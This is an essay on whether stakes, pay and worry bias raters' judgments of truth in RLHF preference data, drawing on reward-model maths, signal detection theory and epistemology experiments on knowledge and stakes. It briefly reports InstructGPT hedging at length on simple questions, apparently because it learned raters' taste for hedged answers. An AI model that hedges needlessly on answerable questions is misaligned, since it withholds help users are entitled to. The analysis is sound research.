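# Whether stakes and incentives bias human judgments of truth in preference ratings

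## What a rater is asked, and what could sway the answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of several outputs is better. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chat assistants, after those models have learned to write fluent text. The people who judge are called raters, or annotators or labelers in much of the technical literature. Some work for pay, and others are ordinary users who click on the answer they like. Preference data are the records of which output they chose. People often treat these records as evidence of which answer is true. Whether that is justified depends on what influences a rater's choice. A person's view of a factual claim might shift with the consequences of being wrong, with pay, or with a wish that the claim were true, and any such shift would enter the data.

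Suppose a man with a fever asks a chat assistant how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in one day. A rater with no medical training sees two answers side by side and has a few minutes to pick one. Answer A gives a maximum in milligrams, divides it into doses, states how many hours to leave between them and explains why the limit exists. Answer B gives no maximum. It tells him to start with the lowest dose on the packet, lists some conditions that call for less, and advises him to ask a pharmacist. The rater thinks she remembers the figure in A, but she isn't certain of it or of B's list of conditions. The claim that matters most is that A's figure is the maximum daily dose for an adult.

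Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. Other questions, such as sums, have answers that a program can check. The painkiller question is awkward because it has a right answer that the rater, in her position, cannot determine.

### From a comparison to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave an early, detailed account of how OpenAI used the procedure to build the model InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36. Each comparison consists of the prompt, the preferred output and the other output.

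Other developers have asked raters for more, such as the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. But Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, that they still reduced the scale to a binary signal to train the reward model. That signal also doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a rater who thinks A's figure is false and one who merely finds A tiring to read leave the same record.

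Developers then train a reward model, which is usually a language model altered so that it outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in two steps. Give every answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that a judge picks A over B be A's share of the combined strength:

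P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Now write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number at all, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of about 1.1 gives three quarters. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference. A high score on its own therefore does not show that a response is true, or even good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the zero level of the score as arbitrary for each prompt.

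Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores much higher.

A small calculation shows where this leads. Say that 75 of 100 raters choose the cautious answer B, and write d for the lead r_B − r_A. The average loss is

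−0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d)

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.75. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where σ(d) = 0.75, or d ≈ 1.1. The gap between the two scores is just the share of raters who chose B, written on another scale. The correct dose appears nowhere in the calculation.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general version, starting from the observed probabilities of choice without assuming that raters have hidden scores. The training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average distance between those observed probabilities and the probabilities implied by the model's scores. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If some set of scores can reproduce the observed probabilities,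 the best-fitting model reproduces them. If no set can, for instance when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, training yields the closest available fit to them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling many raters does not produce a neutral "human preference", since the result also depends on how developers sampled and combined the comparisons.

So the reward model learns whatever influenced the raters' choices. Suppose that on one panel of 100 people, 75 choose B because they believe A's figure is wrong. On a second panel of 100, everyone believes A's figure is probably right, but 75 choose B because mistakes about medicine frighten them. Both panels produce the same records, so the same scores fit both. Their choices on further prompts might differ. If the second panel favours caution on medical questions and fullness on film trivia, the fitted model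 will tend to score cautious medical answers highly, even when the fuller answer is true.

Ouyang and colleagues suspected something similar with InstructGPT, which sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. They had told their raters to reward epistemic humility (roughly, admitting what one does not know), and they guessed that the raters had come to favour hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference. They did not test this explanation.

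In the last stage, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This training can amplify a slight bias in the ratings, which is one reason even slight biases matter. It is hard to tell how much human ratings still shape the newest systems, because AI models now supply some of the preference data and, according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI data in the latest models is not public.

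### Three kinds of practical pressure

Practical concerns can reach the rater by three routes, and an experiment on one of them need not say much about the others.

The stakes of the claim are the harm or loss that someone relying on it would suffer if it were false. A wrong maximum dose for a painkiller could injure the man with the fever, while a wrong release date for a film might make him lose a quiz. Philosophers use the word "stakes" loosely. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, says the notion has had little close study and separates event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. The sense that matters for ratings concerns reliance, and so action.

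These stakes fall on the user, and the rater usually has to imagine them. Ouyang and colleagues first asked the InstructGPT raters to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output.

The rater's incentives are what she personally gains or loses by answering one way. The most obvious is money. OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a labeling task, which gives a contractor some reason to pick the answer she expects the researchers to pick. Ouyang and colleagues list being paid to rate among the influences on the preferences they collected. Approval and comfort can also be incentives. For example, a rater who has taken the dose in answer A for years would find it comforting for A to be right.

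How a rating will be used could also sway the rater. It may help train a model that many people consult, or lead a social platform to remove a post. A rater who would give a friend answer A might choose B if she thinks her rating will shape how a model answers everyone.

The consequence of the label is easy to confuse with the stakes of the claim, since both involve harm to other people. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the developer throws the rating away, which removes the label's consequence but leaves the painkiller just as dangerous.

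### What the pressure could change

Start with the rater's credence, which is how probable she thinks the claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fear might lower it and hope might raise it, without her having learned anything new. (If fear sends her to read the packet, her credence may change too, but then her evidence has changed, and that is how inquiry ought to go.)

To answer "true" or "not true", the rater also needs a threshold, the credence above which she is willing to say "true". Her verdict is the resulting yes-or-no answer. A frightened rater may have the same credence as a calm one and still not say "true", because her threshold is higher.

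Finally, the rater gives her overall preference, A or B. Her view of the dose affects it, but so do length, tone, kindness and how easily a feverish man could follow the advice. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives a longer list of what a reward model combines into one number, including the rater's psychology and the interface she uses. Pressure could therefore change her preference directly, without changing her credence, threshold or verdict.

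Someone who sees only that the rater chose B cannot tell why. She may have doubted the figure, demanded more certainty than usual, or liked B's tone. Even without pressure, a preference is a poor substitute for a judgment of truth. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeler may reward a confident but mistaken answer.

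### Four questions about one dose

Without contradicting herself, the same rater could say that the figure in answer A is probably right, that she does not know it is, that the man should not act on it before he reads the packet, and that B is the better answer to send him. She would be answering four questions: "Is it true?", "Does anyone know it?", "Should one act on it?" and "Which answer is better?"

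The maximum daily dose does not depend on what an overdose would do to the man or on what the rater earns. But consequences plainly matter when deciding whether to act, and in most sensible comparisons of two pieces of advice. If raising the stakes moves the rater from A to B on whether to act or which advice is better, she has not necessarily made a mistake.

"Better" also means different things to different people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Two raters could therefore disagree about whether A or B is better while agreeing about the dose.

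Knowledge is the hard case because philosophers disagree about whether it depends on the consequences of being wrong. Gao describes the two camps in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*. Purists hold that whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge depends only on factors that bear on its truth, such as the quality of the evidence. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold that the consequences of being wrong can also matter.

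The best-known argument for encroachment links knowledge to action. Fantl and McGrath (2007), in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, argue that if someone knows a claim, it is rational for her to act as if it were true. In the painkiller case, the rater may remember the figure well enough for a quiz, but it would be reckless for her to swallow tablets based on that memory. This principle implies that she does not know the figure when tablets are involved, though she may well know it at the quiz, with the same evidence. A purist can reject the principle. *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?* explains that, on the purist view, knowledge and action have different standards because action has to take practical concerns into account and knowledge does not.

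A third position, contextualism, attributes the shift to the word "knows". On the typical version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* describes it, the standard that must be met for "she knows" to be true rises with the stakes for the speaker.

Pragmatic encroachment does not justify wishful thinking. Wanting a claim to be true can be a practical reason to believe it, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) explains, but it does not make the belief justified. If a rater hopes A is right because she has been taking the dose it recommends, neither those who accept pragmatic encroachment nor those who reject it would count her hope as justification for believing A.

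"Bias" therefore needs a narrow meaning to be useful. Here it means a shift in a rater's answer to "Is it true?" with no change in the evidence. A rater can prefer B because overdoses are dangerous without being biased in this sense, but she is biased if the danger leads her to call A's figure false, whether it lowers her confidence in the figure or only raises the confidence she requires before calling it true. She may still be reasonable, since how sure a person should be before saying "true" can depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

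## Why a verdict can change when belief does not

Suppose the rater judging the painkiller answers has a credence of 0.85 that A's figure is correct, and she must mark it "true" or "not true". She could mark a false figure "true", a mistake with loss C1, or mark a correct figure "not true", a mistake with loss C0. These losses include anything she cares about, such as harm to the man with the fever, a bonus she might lose, or her dislike of what the developer will do with the label, so all three kinds of practical pressure can enter the same calculation.

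### How sure is sure enough

If her credence is p, saying "true" is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C1. Saying "not true" is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of pC0. "True" is at least as good a choice when

(1 − p)C1 ≤ pC0

Adding pC1 to both sides gives C1 ≤ p(C1 + C0), and dividing gives

p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C0)

The right-hand side is her threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, and her credence of 0.85 is well above it. If wrongly saying "true" is nine times as bad as wrongly saying "not true", the threshold is 0.9, and the same credence yields "not true". In units of C0, the expected loss is 1.35 for "true" and 0.85 for "not true".

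The rule is a case of what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion: choose the act with the greater expected value. He points out that a choice between two acts depends only on ratios of differences in value, so multiplying the harm from both errors by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged. High stakes therefore don't always raise the credence needed to say "true". If leaving the fever untreated were as dangerous as an overdose, the threshold for the painkiller figure would return to 0.5. The threshold can also fall below 0.5. Someone who hears the claim "this mushroom is poisonous" may sensibly say "true" with a credence of only 0.2, because throwing away a safe mushroom does so little harm.

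To someone else reading the verdict, "not true" looks like a report that the figure is wrong, though the rater thinks it far more likely to be right. An "unsure" button would help. If pressing it carried a penalty of half of C0, it would be her best choice at nine-to-one penalties, with an expected penalty of 0.5 C0, against 0.85 C0 for "not true" and 1.35 C0 for "true".

People do seem to move a threshold of this kind, at least in simple perceptual tasks. Jackson, in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, reviews experiments in which participants judge whether dots on a screen tend to drift left or right. They do as many rounds as they can in a fixed time and earn money for each correct answer. The experimenters raise the stakes by adding a pause of, say, four seconds after each wrong answer, which leaves less time to earn. Participants then slow down and make fewer mistakes.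 Researchers usually model such a choice as evidence that builds up for each option until it reaches a threshold. They can estimate the threshold separately from the rate at which evidence builds up, and the estimates indicate that people change the threshold with the stakes. One important difference from rating is that someone watching dots can keep looking until she is sure enough, while a rater with no way to check a dose can only withhold her "true".

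### Caution or confusion

One verdict can't show where a rater's threshold lies. A few hundred can show more, provided that someone already knows which of the claims are true. Let H be the share of true claims that she marks "true", and F the share of false claims that she marks "true". Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, turns these shares into two measures:

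d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas assume that each claim seems more or less plausible to the rater, and that true claims seem more plausible on average. They also assume that plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for true and false claims. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the point above which she says "true", measured from halfway between those middles. A positive c means that she is reluctant to say "true".

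Suppose a calm rater marks as "true" 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. After someone tells her that her mistakes could injure people, she marks only 69% and 7% as "true". The z-values are now about 0.5 and −1.5. Her d′ is still close to 2, so she separates true claims from false ones about as well as before, but her c has risen to about 0.5, which means she is less willing to call any claim "true".

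This shift agrees with the threshold formula. If half the claims are true and the rater's credences are accurate, her best criterion is ln(C1/C0)/d′. With a d′ of 2, a criterion of 0.5 is best if wrongly saying "true" is about 2.7 times as bad for her as the opposite mistake, and her threshold is then 0.73. If it were nine times as bad, she would mark only 46% of the true claims "true", and 2% of the false ones.

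A tired rater might mark 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones "true". Her c is 0, like the calm rater's, but her d′ has dropped to about 1. On true claims alone, she looks the same as the frightened rater, because both have fallen from 84% to 69%. An experiment on stakes therefore needs false claims as well as true ones.

Even then, c describes a pattern in the verdicts but doesn't identify its cause. Fear might have raised the frightened rater's threshold. Or it might have made every claim seem a little less plausible to her while her threshold stayed the same, and H and F would have fallen in exactly the same way. Telling a change in caution from a general loss of confidence requires a separate measure of her confidence.

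### The same choice from fear or from doubt

Ordinary preference data hold even less information, since they contain neither an answer key nor a verdict on any particular claim. To see what gets lost, let the rater value each answer by the rule

value = helpfulness − s × probability of error

where s is how much an error matters to her, in the same units as helpfulness. Give answer A a helpfulness of 2 and a probability of error of 0.15, which matches her credence of 0.85 in its figure. Answer B is less helpful, at 1, but has only a 0.05 probability of error. With s at 5, A is worth 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and B is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A leads by 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that lead into a 62% chance that she prefers A.

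If s rises to 20, A's value falls to −1 and B's to 0, and she prefers A only 27% of the time. Several different changes in her mind would produce that number.

| What has changed | s | Helpfulness of A, B | Probability of error in A, B | A's lead | A preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2, 1 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Errors matter more to her | 20 | 2, 1 | 0.15, 0.05 | −1 | 27% |
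| She has come to doubt A | 5 | 2, 1 | 0.45, 0.05 | −1 | 27% |
| She has come to doubt both answers | 5 | 2, 1 | 0.60, 0.20 | −1 | 27% |
| She finds A less helpful | 5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.15, 0.05 | −1 | 27% |

A reward model that fits any of the last four rows will score B above A by the same margin.

More comparisons help a little to tell worry from doubt. Suppose the rater also compares two answers to another question, one matching A in helpfulness and risk and the other matching B. If errors in general now matter more to her, her preference for the fuller answer drops to 27% there too. If she has only come to doubt A's figure, that preference stays at 62%. But fear may well make her doubt everything she reads. Multiplying every probability of error by four changes her valuations exactly as multiplying s by four does, because only the product of the two enters the formula, so no number of such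 comparisons can separate general doubt from worry.

Jeffrey saw a related weakness in inferring people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break should be glad to bet a dollar at even odds that it will hold. If they have only moderate means, they would be foolish to bet a thousand dollars at the same odds, even though their opinion of the ice is the same. Jeffrey compared acceptable odds to the mercury in a thermometer, which indicates the temperature reliably only within a certain range. The stakes in choosing between answers about drug doses may likewise be too high for the choice to indicate belief reliably.

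### Asking for a probability instead

The natural remedy is to ask the rater how likely she thinks the figure is to be correct, and let someone else set the threshold for accepting it. Philosophers of science debated the same remedy for scientists in the 1950s.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, a step he took to be part of any scientific method. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We would demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level, since a 5 per cent level means accepting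 a certain kind of mistake one time in twenty.

Rudner's argument concerns what acceptance involves, and he expressly left it to the sociology and psychology of science to find out whether scientists actually make such value judgments. His argument therefore gives a careful rater a reason to raise her threshold when errors are dangerous, but no evidence that raters do. Wavell later objected that Rudner had proved his point only for hypotheses that people accept for social or medical purposes, and not for acceptance whose sole aim is to advance knowledge. Much rating work is practical in this sense, because somebody will read the model's answers and act on them.

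Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. Finding a sample free of live virus makes it probable to some degree that the whole batch is safe. That probability may be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child, so a scientist who either accepts or rejects the hypothesis will fail one of them. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would give the wrong result for everyone with less to lose. The scientist can serve both by reporting the probability and letting each decide whether it is high enough.

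The same case applies to rating. A claim about a dose may come up both in a quiz and in a sickroom, and a single label of "true" or "not true" can't suit both. A credence of 0.85 can, because the quiz player can answer on that basis and the man with the fever can see that he should check the packet.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to determine that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept another hypothesis, that the probability is p. If accepting a hypothesis always requires judging how serious a mistake would be, so does accepting this one. A rater who writes down 0.85 has decided that she has thought hard enough to choose 0.85 over 0.75, and she might have thought longer if more had depended on it.

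Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. Still, he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his own view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. He wrote that such difficulties might defeat his view but could not save the idea that scientists should accept hypotheses.

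Rudner's objection seems to apply better to the number a rater reports than to her credence. She can be fairly confident of something without first concluding that her confidence is 85%, but to report a number she must decide to stop deliberating, round it off and let it stand. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele makes a similar case about scientists who advise governments. She agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but reaches his conclusion from the form in which advisers must communicate their results and the difference between private and public decisions.

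A rating form can also force this kind of decision. If it only allows steps of 0.1, a rater whose probability is 0.85 has to round up or down, and fear may lead her to choose 0.8. That distorts the record far less than changing "true" to "not true". A worse problem is that she might deliberately report 0.6 to keep a risky figure away from patients, unless something such as a payment rule rewards her for reporting honest probabilities.

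### When the question is who knows

The discussion so far has not depended on what knowledge is, but many people would describe the rater's hesitation by saying that she doesn't *know* the figure is right. Philosophers usually argue about such remarks using a story about a bank.

In Jackson's version, it is Friday afternoon and the queue at the bank is long. Bill decides to deposit his cheque on Saturday, since nothing depends on depositing it sooner. Hannah stops him in the street and asks whether the bank will be open tomorrow. He says he knows it will, because he was there on a Saturday a couple of months ago. Hannah and her wife Sarah also remember it being open on a Saturday, but they have a large bill due and must deposit their cheque before Monday. Hannah tells Sarah that the man doesn't know. Each remark seems right to many philosophers when it is made, although Hannah denies what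 Bill said.

Contextualists such as Keith DeRose, who devised the original bank cases, can accept both remarks. Bill uses "know" to mean something like knowing by relaxed standards, and Hannah uses it to mean knowing by strict ones. Bill meets the relaxed standard and fails the strict one, so both speak the truth. This view has advantages, since contextualists don't have to say that either speaker has the facts wrong or reasons badly. They can also explain why Hannah judges Bill by a standard that depends on her stakes rather than his, because she wants to learn whether she can rely on what he told her. But Bill and Hannah certainly appear to disagree. Contextualists have to say that this appearance is an illusion, and that there is no further question of whether Bill knows, apart from any particular standard.

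Interest-relative invariantists hold that "know" means the same thing for every speaker, but that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for that person at that time. Stanley defends this view, the best-known form of pragmatic encroachment, in *Knowledge And Practical Interests*. On his view, Bill knows the bank will be open but Hannah does not, even though she has much the same evidence.

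The main support for the view is the principle that people can act on what they know. *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (Fantl and McGrath, 2019) explains that whether a person's position is strong enough for her to rely on a claim can vary with the stakes, even if that position allows for knowledge. If knowledge requires a position strong enough for reliance, then whether she knows the claim can also vary with the stakes.

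A purist, who rejects the principle, has to accept that someone might know the bank will be open and yet should not rely on it. Another critic might keep the principle but insist that knowledge requires certainty, which is enough for reliance at any stakes. But then people know very little, and Bill, with his two-month-old memory, does not know. Fantl and McGrath say they would gladly give up the claim that knowledge depends on stakes if someone could defend the certainty requirement. They know of no adequate defence, so they accept the claim "reluctantly".

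They also reject a common summary of their position, that the higher the stakes, the harder it is to know. They claim only that some pairs of cases differ in knowledge because they differ in stakes. *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism* describes a man on his way to a shop who could check its location on his phone. If he doesn't check and is right, he gains a few seconds of undistracted walking, and if he is wrong, he has to walk a few extra blocks. The loss is about twenty times the gain, so by the threshold formula he should rely on his belief only if its probability is at least 20/21, or about 0.952. In the story it is at most 0.95. On this view he doesn't know where the shop is, although almost nothing is at stake. Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, similarly distinguishes the downside of being wrong from whether it is appropriate to assume the claim in one's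 reasoning. He thinks people's judgments about knowledge respond to whether the assumption is appropriate.

On this view, Hannah may come to know that the bank opens on Saturday just by learning that she won't need the money until Thursday, which tells her nothing about the bank. Fantl and McGrath admit that this is counterintuitive, but argue that their opponents face a similar problem. Suppose you know that a politician is honest, and then read leaked emails that suggest otherwise. When the emails turn out to be forgeries, you regain your knowledge at once. That also seems too quick, but a purist has to accept it. The comparison makes Hannah's case only somewhat less odd, because news of a forgery bears on whether the politician is honest. A separate difficulty is that nothing is at stake for Bill, so on this view he does know, and Hannah speaks falsely when she denies it.

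### What high stakes do to a thinker

Classical invariantists hold that the stakes change neither the meaning of "know" nor how strong the evidence must be for knowledge. Nagel (2008), in *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of changing stakes*, explains the bank judgments on this view without dismissing them as mistakes. She argues that people who are reluctant to credit a high-stakes thinker with knowledge are usually noticing a real difference in how that person thinks, one that every traditional theory of knowledge already counts as relevant.

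Nagel's argument rests on what psychologists call need for closure, the desire to have any settled answer to a question. She compares it to a thermostat, because it controls when a person stops weighing evidence and forms a belief. A strong wish to avoid mistakes lowers the need for closure, while time pressure, fatigue, noise and tedium raise it. In one experiment, participants had to identify digits that flashed briefly on a screen, and could repeat the flash as often as they liked. Those with a low need for closure kept looking longest, while those with a high need stopped soonest and reported the most confidence in their first guesses.

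In Stanley's version of the story, the low-stakes Hannah says she knows the bank will be open. The high-stakes Hannah remembers her earlier visit, but after Sarah tells her that banks change their hours, she says she doesn't know. A natural reading is that the high-stakes Hannah hasn't made up her mind. Without a settled belief, she lacks knowledge on any ordinary account, so we don't need a new theory of knowledge to explain why she doesn't know.

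A defender of encroachment will want to stipulate that both Hannahs are equally confident. Nagel replies with a case about twin doctors. Mack, an oncologist, hurries through a complicated file late in the day, gives a diagnosis on which a patient's life depends, and rushes off to buy a present. Jack works calmly through the same file as a practice test and ends up exactly as confident as Mack. We more readily say that Jack knows. But a person with so much at stake would normally need longer to become that confident, so we assume Mack's confidence comes from haste, which makes people less accurate. Nagel (2010) argues more generally in *Epistemic Anxiety and Adaptive Invariantism* that we expect people with more at stake to collect more evidence because that is a sensible use of effort, not because we hold them to a higher standard of knowledge.

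This explains the worried Hannah better than it explains her remark about Bill. Bill is relaxed, and his belief is as settled as it was before she stopped him. A classical invariantist has to say that either he or Hannah is wrong about whether he knows, perhaps because she judges him as though he shared her worry. Contextualists can explain this case more easily. But when the person being judged is also the person at risk, Nagel's account needs the fewest new assumptions of the three, because it uses effects that psychologists have measured for other reasons.

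Higher stakes affect raters in ways that are hard to predict. They should make a rater search for longer if the task lets her, and whatever she finds will rightly change her credence. If she can't search, she may not settle on an answer, and a form with only two options will record her indecision as "not true". A rater who is tired or short of time is likely to settle early and feel surer than she should, even when the stakes are high. Extra effort doesn't always improve judgment either. Nagel cites a survey of research on accountability which found that higher stakes weakened sixteen biases but strengthened five. In one experiment, participants with more at stake let irrelevant details, such as how many houseplants a student owned, influence their estimates of the student's grades. So stakes can change a rater's credence, sensitivity and threshold together, whichever theory of knowledge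 is correct.

None of the three camps holds that the stakes change whether the claim itself is true, in this case whether the bank is open on Saturday. Contextualists say that the meaning of "know" shifts with the stakes, interest-relative invariantists say that knowledge itself shifts, and Nagel says that the thinker's state of mind shifts. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) reports one of several experiments that have found little or no stakes effect among ordinary people. Its stories keep the truth of the claim fixed, since both the low-stakes and the high-stakes version end by telling the reader that the bank will be open on Saturday morning.

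## Vignette experiments on stakes and knowledge

Most of the evidence on whether stakes affect people's judgments about knowledge comes from vignettes, short stories followed by a question. Typically the experimenter writes two versions that differ in how much someone stands to lose, gives each to a different group, and compares the answers. Some researchers describe a character's evidence and ask whether he knows, while others ask how much evidence he would need in order to know. A few ask readers to imagine saying "I know", raise the stakes, and then ask whether they stand by the claim. Stakes barely affect the answers when the evidence is fixed and people only have to say whether someone knows, but they matter a good deal when people can ask for more evidence or take back a claim.

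### The same evidence with more to lose

Rose and colleagues used a version of the bank story in which the man who claims to know is also the one at risk. Bob suggests to his wife that they wait until Saturday to deposit their money, and she points out that lots of banks close on Saturdays. He replies that he knows the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the low-stakes version, it doesn't much matter when they deposit the money. In the high-stakes version, they have written a large and important cheque, which the bank will refuse unless they deposit the money before Monday.

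The researchers gave one of the two versions to each of 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries, in 14 languages. They first asked whether it was very important for the couple to deposit the money. More than a fifth answered incorrectly, which left 3,530 for the analysis. Of these, 85% of the low-stakes group and 82% of the high-stakes group said that Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" was true. This difference is statistically significant in such a large sample, but Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.051. Values below 0.1 are conventionally considered too weak to count even as a small effect.

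Some readers might have agreed with Bob only because they took his point of view. In the same way, someone may say that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until two doctors showed that bacteria do, without meaning that anyone really knew something false. Rose and colleagues therefore added a stricter question, which offered a choice between "Bob knows the bank will be open" and "Bob thinks he knows" but "doesn't actually know". This time 63% of the low-stakes group and 58% of the high-stakes group said that he knew (Cramér's V = 0.054). Rewording the question changed the share who said he knew by more than 20 percentage points, while putting the couple's finances in danger changed it by five at most.

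Stakes had a significant effect on the first question only in Spain, the UK and Japan, and on the stricter one only in Germany and the United States. No site showed an effect on both. With 19 sites and the usual 5% significance level, about one site per question should show an effect by chance. A further analysis gave no sign that the effect of stakes differed between sites.

Earlier experiments in the United States had mostly produced similar results. Buckwalter, and separately Feltz and Zarpentine, found no stakes effect in 2010. Researchers disagree about whether a study that May and colleagues published the same year found one. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) say it did in *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, while Rose and colleagues list it among the studies that did not.

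Sripada and Stanley (2012) did report a stakes effect, in two of the three pairs of stories they wrote for *Empirical Tests of Interest-Relative Invariantism*. Their character, Hannah, is allergic to Mongolian pine nuts and is eating noodles that might have some on top. Readers rated how much they agreed that she knows there are none. Rose and colleagues object that the effect looks smaller than one point on a seven-point scale, and that the average answers seem close to neutral at both low and high stakes. On that reading, higher stakes made people who were already undecided slightly less willing to say that Hannah knows.

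The effect also proved hard to repeat. In a preregistered replication, Francis and colleagues found no effect in the two pairs where Sripada and Stanley had found one, but did find one in the remaining pair, where Sripada and Stanley had not. In that pair, readers also rated Hannah's evidence as weaker when more was at stake, although the evidence was meant to be the same. That could explain why fewer of them credited her with knowledge, but so could the order of the questions, since everyone rated the evidence immediately before rating her knowledge. Sripada and Stanley had defended this order by arguing that readers might otherwise consider only whether Hannah turns out to be right.

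The stakes in these stories may not have differed enough to affect people's judgments. To test this, Francis and colleagues wrote six stories with four levels of stakes each. In one, a researcher called Elaine is making a vaccine and correctly following every step on a checklist. At the lowest level, a mistake would give one volunteer something like a mild cold. At the highest, it would kill 100 volunteers after several days of excruciating pain. The analysis covered 97 people, who each read all 24 versions and rated either the statement that the character knows or the statement that she doesn't. Their ratings hardly changed between the levels. There was weak evidence of an effect in one of two statistical analyses of the vaccine story, but no two levels differed reliably. However, readers agreed strongly at every level that the characters knew, and the stakes might have mattered more if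 the characters' evidence had been weaker.

The story about Bob has a related limitation, since both versions tell the reader that he is right about Saturday. Someone who thinks of knowledge as being right for a decent reason has no cause to change her answer when the cheque gets bigger. The rater judging the painkiller answers, however, hasn't been told that A's figure is correct. Rose and colleagues' result is good evidence that high stakes alone seldom lead people to deny knowledge to someone they know is right. But nobody in the experiment had to judge whether the bank would be open, so the result can't show whether worry makes people doubt a claim that might be false.

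### Taking Keith's word for it

In philosophers' usual version of the bank story, the speaker says "I know" when little is at stake and "I don't know" when a lot is. Contextualists expect people to agree with both statements. Turri (2017), in *Epistemic Contextualism: An Idle Hypothesis*, points out that people might agree with both simply because they generally trust what others say about their own minds.

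He tested this with a story about a couple, Keith and Jane, that didn't mention the stakes. Keith remembers that the bank was open two Saturdays ago. Half of the 199 participants read a version in which Keith says he therefore knows it will be open tomorrow, and the other half read one in which he says he doesn't know. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, agreement that Keith's remark was true averaged 4.58 when he claimed to know and 4.49 when he denied it. Participants thus tended to agree with whatever Keith said about his own knowledge, and the pattern that contextualists had offered as evidence appeared without any change in stakes.

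Another of Turri's experiments, with 201 people, bears more directly on ratings because he also asked whether the claim itself was true, which the story left open. Agreement that the bank is open tomorrow averaged 5.08 when little was at stake and 4.27, close to neutral, when the couple's cheques depended on it. Ratings of Keith's evidence fell from 5.66 to 4.75, though he had the same memory in both versions, and agreement that he believes the bank is open fell from 6.36 to 4.99.

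This fall in truth ratings would be bias in the sense defined earlier if readers had no new evidence about the claim, but the two versions differed in more than the money. In the high-stakes version, Jane asks her question anxiously instead of calmly, and Keith says he doesn't know. A reader may reasonably treat Keith's doubt as a hint about the bank. Even in the story without stakes, his denial lowered the average truth rating from 5.00 to 4.64, a little under half the fall in the other experiment. The rest could come from the stakes, Jane's anxiety, or chance differences between the two samples. In Turri's parallel story, a couple needs a direct flight to Chicago, either to see a basketball game or to deliver a donated liver before it spoils. There the truth rating fell from 4.73 to 4.24, which was not statistically significant.

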